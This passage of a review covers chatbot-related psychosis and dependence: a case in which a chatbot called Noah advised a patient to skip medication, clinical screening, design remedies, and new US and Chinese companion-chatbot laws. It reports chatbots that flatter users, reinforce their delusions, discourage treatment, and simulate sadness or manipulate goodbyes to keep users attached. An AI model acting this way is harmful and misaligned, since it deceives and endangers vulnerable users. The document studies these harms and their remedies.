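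With his and his parents' agreement, the team switched him to injections of the same drug, two in the first eight days and then one a month, so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take it. They asked about the relationship and pointed out that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but avoided arguing about whether Noah was right. In four weekly 45-minute sessions, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic language models, not sentient clinicians. He and the team also wrote a safety plan under which he would delete his chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory and use the chatbot only for short, supervised tasks. For support, he would turn mainly to an in-person group for people with social anxiety.

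Over about three months, he held his delusions less firmly, used the chatbot less and went to more social groups. He also began to say he was disappointed in the chatbot for "misleading" him.

Nobody can tell which change helped most, but it was most likely the injections, because his condition closely tracked how reliably he accepted them. There is good evidence that long-acting injections help prevent relapse in general, but Palaniyappan and Krishnadas acknowledge that nobody has yet tested them in patients who miss doses on a chatbot's advice.

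The case fits the models of psychosis best. The patient's delusions came before his heavy use of the chatbot, Noah, so Noah did not start the illness, but the chatbot did interfere with treatment. The team also borrowed from the treatment of shared delusion, but restricted his use of the chatbot instead of banning it. Deleting the history and memory probably ended Noah as he had known it, and attachment theory predicts that he would grieve that loss. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas mention disappointment but no grief, perhaps because he had agreed to the plan and had other people to turn to.

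### Questions for patients

Palaniyappan and Krishnadas advise psychiatrists to ask about chatbots when a patient who spends a lot of time online seems not to respond to early treatment for psychosis. They suggest asking how many hours a day the patient uses a chatbot, and whether the patient keeps the conversations secret or relies on the chatbot for emotional support. They give no data on how well these questions identify patients at risk. Their own patient was guarded, and it took a peer-support worker to find out about Noah, so what patients disclose may depend on who asks.

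*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends asking about chatbots whenever someone develops new psychosis, unstable moods or problem behaviour. It advises clinicians to ask what the patient uses the chatbot for, how human it seems, how far they trust what it tells them, and whether use clusters around sleepless nights, intoxication or stress. Clinician and patient can read excerpts of the chats together, and relatives can learn to watch for warning signs such as social withdrawal.

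The answers could help a clinician choose between frameworks. A patient who trusts the chatbot as an expert needs to learn how it produces its responses, while one who depends on it for comfort needs other sources of comfort. If a patient's sleepless nights began before the long conversations, the chatbot is less likely to have caused them.

Whether the patient has tried and failed to stop is the question that best separates addiction from a bond, but neither list includes it. The questionnaire that Sarma's group is developing does. Clinicians should probably also ask what good the chatbot does, since the Danish hospital notes described nearly as many patients with seemingly constructive uses as with harmful ones.

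### Time limits and break reminders

Time limits follow from the addiction model. So does switching off notifications, because cues trigger wanting in Robinson and Berridge's theory. A reminder to take a break should work less well than a limit, because someone with impaired control has already failed to act on their own decisions to stop and can easily dismiss a pop-up.

*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* recommends break prompts and "sleep nudges" for people who use chatbots intensively, but adds that researchers still need to test ways of preventing AI psychosis. Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment specific to problematic chatbot use. Reddit users who had tried cutting down or quitting were about evenly split on whether it helped.

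A daily limit can also miss harmful use. The man with five virtual lovers spent only about two hours a day with them, and his work and sleep still suffered. Under the stress-vulnerability model, two hours of use after midnight is worse than two hours in the afternoon, so a sleep nudge is better than a daily limit for someone at risk of psychosis. A student neglecting coursework may need the daily limit more.

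### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

People who favour reminders assume that users form bonds partly because they mistake what the chatbot is. The review *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care* reports concerns that users who falsely believe a chatbot cares can become strongly attached, then disillusioned when they realise what it is. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) argues that a single notice is not enough and calls for frequent reminders during emotionally sensitive conversations.

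Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, warned against relying on such reminders in an opinion paper in February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they think it is a mistake to expect much benefit for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. They also fear that reminding isolated people that nobody is there could deepen their distress. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee radio station, reports a further concern that users who remember they are talking to a machine may confide more, without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

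They think some reminders could be useful if worded and timed carefully. But their paper is an argument, not an experiment. Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works, says the two want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best.

The existing evidence supports their first point more than their others. Many users already know that they are talking to an AI when they see the reminder. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this "dual consciousness", in which users feel connected to a chatbot while knowing that it cannot truly care for them. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, the label "AI" reduced closeness by about half a point, but the comparison group believed they were talking to a human. Replika users don't start with that belief. Reminders may do more for children, and for users whose role-play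 has started to feel real. Someone with a firm delusion will probably explain the reminder away.

Warning users that the chatbot tends to agree regardless of the facts might achieve more than reminding them that it is a machine, which most already know. Dohnány and colleagues report that people typically underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are, so this warning would tell them something new. In Chandra and colleagues' simulations, warning users about sycophancy reduced false certainty but did not eliminate it. The 19-year-old received this kind of explanation from clinicians he was getting to know, not from a pop-up.

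### Ending a bond gradually

Attachment theory supports cutting down chatbot use slowly while other people take over as sources of comfort. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of advice for designers, includes some ways a chatbot could help with this. It could guide users towards human contact and care and, in an emergency, suggest contacting a trusted person they had already named.

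There is much more evidence for replacing a chatbot with human contact than for separating from it gradually. In the trial by Li, Folk and colleagues, texting a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did, but that does not show that attached users would accept a person in place of the chatbot. GPT-4o's retirement came with two weeks' notice, which was barely gradual.

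A company retiring a model could test whether reducing access gradually is easier on users than ending it all at once. It could randomly assign willing users to either a fixed end date or two months of shrinking daily access, then compare their mood, sleep and contact with friends. If attachment theory is right, the second group should suffer less. The addiction model's prediction is less clear, since continued access could also prolong the habit.

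Some users may not need to end the bond. The man with five virtual lovers kept his chatbot and changed only the kind of relationship he had with it.

### Bringing in disagreement

Under the folie à deux and belief amplification frameworks, interrupting the exchange between user and chatbot may help. Another person can interrupt it, or the chatbot can disagree with the user. The opinion piece in Undark recommends that when chatbots detect signs of psychosis, they stop mirroring delusions and direct the user to human support.

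Besides offering a second opinion, a friend who understands chatbots can tell the user that a chatbot's confidence is weak evidence that it is right. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people use a speaker's confidence to judge how much to believe them. But a chatbot sounds fluent and certain whether or not it is right, and its certainty may come from staying consistent with what it wrote earlier.

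Less biased evidence helped people solve Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, but that study was not about delusions, which by definition resist contrary evidence. The woman who believed she could reach her dead brother relapsed while using a model she found much harder to manipulate, so a chatbot that disagrees more may not be enough once someone is ill.

Removing the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations could also interrupt the loop. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, a chatbot's delusional messages had a lasting influence on its later ones, and starting a new conversation without memory should remove that influence. Kirk and colleagues found that memory did little to strengthen bonds, but their participants were not building a delusion with the chatbot over several weeks.

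### What companies have changed

OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic April 2025 update within days, and by September ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. These changes address what the chatbot writes, in line with the belief amplification framework. Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours a day, a remedy for addiction, and then ended open-ended chat for them.

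Moore, Mock and colleagues independently tested models by replaying real delusional conversations. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion but still sometimes expressed romantic interest, so OpenAI had made much more progress on delusions than on emotional reliance. The test assessed only the models' replies, so it cannot show whether fewer users became ill.

OpenAI has also helped write the rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children, then dropped it after child-safety groups criticised both the measure and the use of a ballot. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI then supported the state's new law, saying that it "pairs strong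 protections with continued access to useful AI tools". But a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed a June draft unless lawmakers made it less prescriptive, and a startup group objected to the cost.

Although OpenAI supported the law, eight states sued the company in October 2026 for allegedly harming children and deceiving adults, as Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

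### Duties already in force

By September 2026, twelve US states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Three of the laws were already in force, including New York's and California's.

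California's current law, SB 243, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is AI only where a reasonable person might think it was human. For users they know to be under 18, companies must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, give reminders at least every three hours that it is not human and that the user should take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. The law mostly addresses suicide and deception, and its only remedy for overuse is a mild one, the break reminder.

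China's rules for services that offer continuing emotional interaction took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), companies must not design these services to replace real social contact or induce addiction. If they detect a risk to a user's life, they must intervene and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. They must also make it easy to leave a conversation, and must not prolong it to keep the user there. That last rule targets the manipulative replies to users' goodbyes that De Freitas describes.

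Summaries of the Chinese rules differ on who must see a reminder after two hours. Latham & Watkins say it is required for users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction. CADE's *China introduces rules for AI companion services and emotional interaction* lists it separately from the duty to intervene when someone relies on the chatbot too much, which suggests it applies to everyone.

### Stricter rules for minors in 2027

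California's governor signed a second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Known as Adam's Law, it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, according to Lecher. New York's governor signed a law against "unsafe AI companion features" on 28 October. The table compares both laws with the rules already in force in China. Details of the American laws come from the bill text on CalMatters (2026) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

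| | California, mostly from 1 July 2027 | New York, from 1 January 2027 | China, since 15 July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Under-18s, or all users if the company does not determine ages | Under-18s, and anyone the company has not established to be an adult | Everyone, with extra rules for minors and elderly people |
| Time | One hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes this | No limit | Two-hour reminders, plus time limits for minors |
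| Bond | No claims of emotion, simulated romance or encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support | No suggestion that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user | No inducing emotional dependence; no virtual partners or relatives for minors |
| Agreement | No excessive praise or flattery | No flattery or sycophancy | No excessive catering to users |
| Memory | Off by default, with exceptions from age 16 | No use of personal or health details from earlier sessions, or from more than 12 hours before | Users can delete their history |

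Companies must take "reasonable measures" to prevent what the Californian entries on bonds and agreement describe, so a single lapse may not break the law. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the Californian law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals the existing rules for known minors, but most of the new duties begin on 1 July. Unless another provision covers the months in between, minors in California may have less protection in the first half of 2027 than they have now.

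China's view of chatbot harm is the closest to the addiction model. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) traces the draft rules to a Chinese safety framework that listed "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" among AI's risks. The final rules also treat damage to users' real relationships as a harm in itself. This is closer to Horton and Wohl's worry about bonds that replace all others.

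New York's law is mainly about the bond between users and chatbots. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users neglect them, which exploits the users' attachment and makes them feel guilty. This resembles De Freitas's theory that chatbots engage people's motivation to look after others.

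Adam's Law combines several theories. The time limits and the ban on notifications by default fit the addiction model, and the rules on romance and emotional reliance fit attachment theory and parasocial research. According to the committee's analysis, sycophancy distorts reality by reinforcing users' beliefs, which is the concern behind belief amplification. But the final law restricts only praise and flattery that are out of proportion to the context, which would not cover a chatbot soberly agreeing with a user that the neighbours were spying on them. New York's ban on "sycophancy" may cover this case, though that state's law does not define the word.

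Neither American list of banned behaviours mentions delusions, and both laws mainly protect children. Three of the four patients in the detailed case reports were adults, as was the patient who talked to Noah. Adults in New York will get the stricter chatbot only until the company establishes their age. China's rules protect adults too, but exclude services that do not offer continuing emotional interaction, such as work assistants and question-answering tools. This could leave out some general-purpose assistants, which most people in the US survey used for social or personal purposes.

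### Where the remedies conflict

The classical treatment for folie à deux is quick separation, but attachment theory predicts that sudden loss will cause distress. The right pace probably depends on the immediate danger. If a chatbot is telling a psychotic patient to stop his medication, a two-month taper is too slow, but someone who is merely lonely does not need an overnight ban. The 19-year-old's team compromised by stopping the private conversations while allowing brief supervised use.

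The new laws could themselves cause sudden losses. A 16-year-old in New York may have talked to the same companion for two years when, on 1 January, it has to stop claiming feelings, describing itself as a friend and recalling what she confided the day before. She may experience this much as users experienced the Replika update of 2023. New York's law does not require companies to warn users about the change, and China's rules on advance notice apply when a company closes a service. Researchers could study the effects by comparing teenagers in New York with those in neighbouring states, provided companies change their chatbots only where the law requires it.

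Making chatbots warmer can also conflict with protecting users. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes an experiment in which people discussed something stressful with a chatbot. Their stress fell most when the chatbot both validated their feelings and disclosed something about "itself", and less when it did only one. The new laws would rule out many such disclosures to minors. These disclosures also look like proof to users who already suspect that the chatbot is conscious.

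A chatbot could in principle be kind without claiming to have feelings, even when it disagrees with a user. Therapists who treat psychosis with cognitive behavioural therapy already combine sympathy with gentle questioning. Building a chatbot that does this may be harder, since Kirk and colleagues found that making a model warmer also made it more sycophantic. Warmth brought their participants no lasting benefit on average, so most users might lose little from a less warm chatbot. That average may not apply to someone with nobody else to talk to.

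Attachment theory and the addiction model also have different implications for how available a chatbot should be. A one-hour limit may curb a habit, but it could also cut a frightened teenager off from a source of comfort. California's time limit has no exception for a child in crisis, though the law separately requires a referral to a crisis service.

Memory is the hardest case because the same information that lets a chatbot build on a delusion could also help it detect that someone is getting worse. Tobey and colleagues report that Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to step up their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. New York's law appears to stop a chatbot from using what a minor said about their mental health in an earlier session, even to detect that the minor is having suicidal thoughts for a third night. California's restriction on memory exempts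 information necessary for a child's safety.
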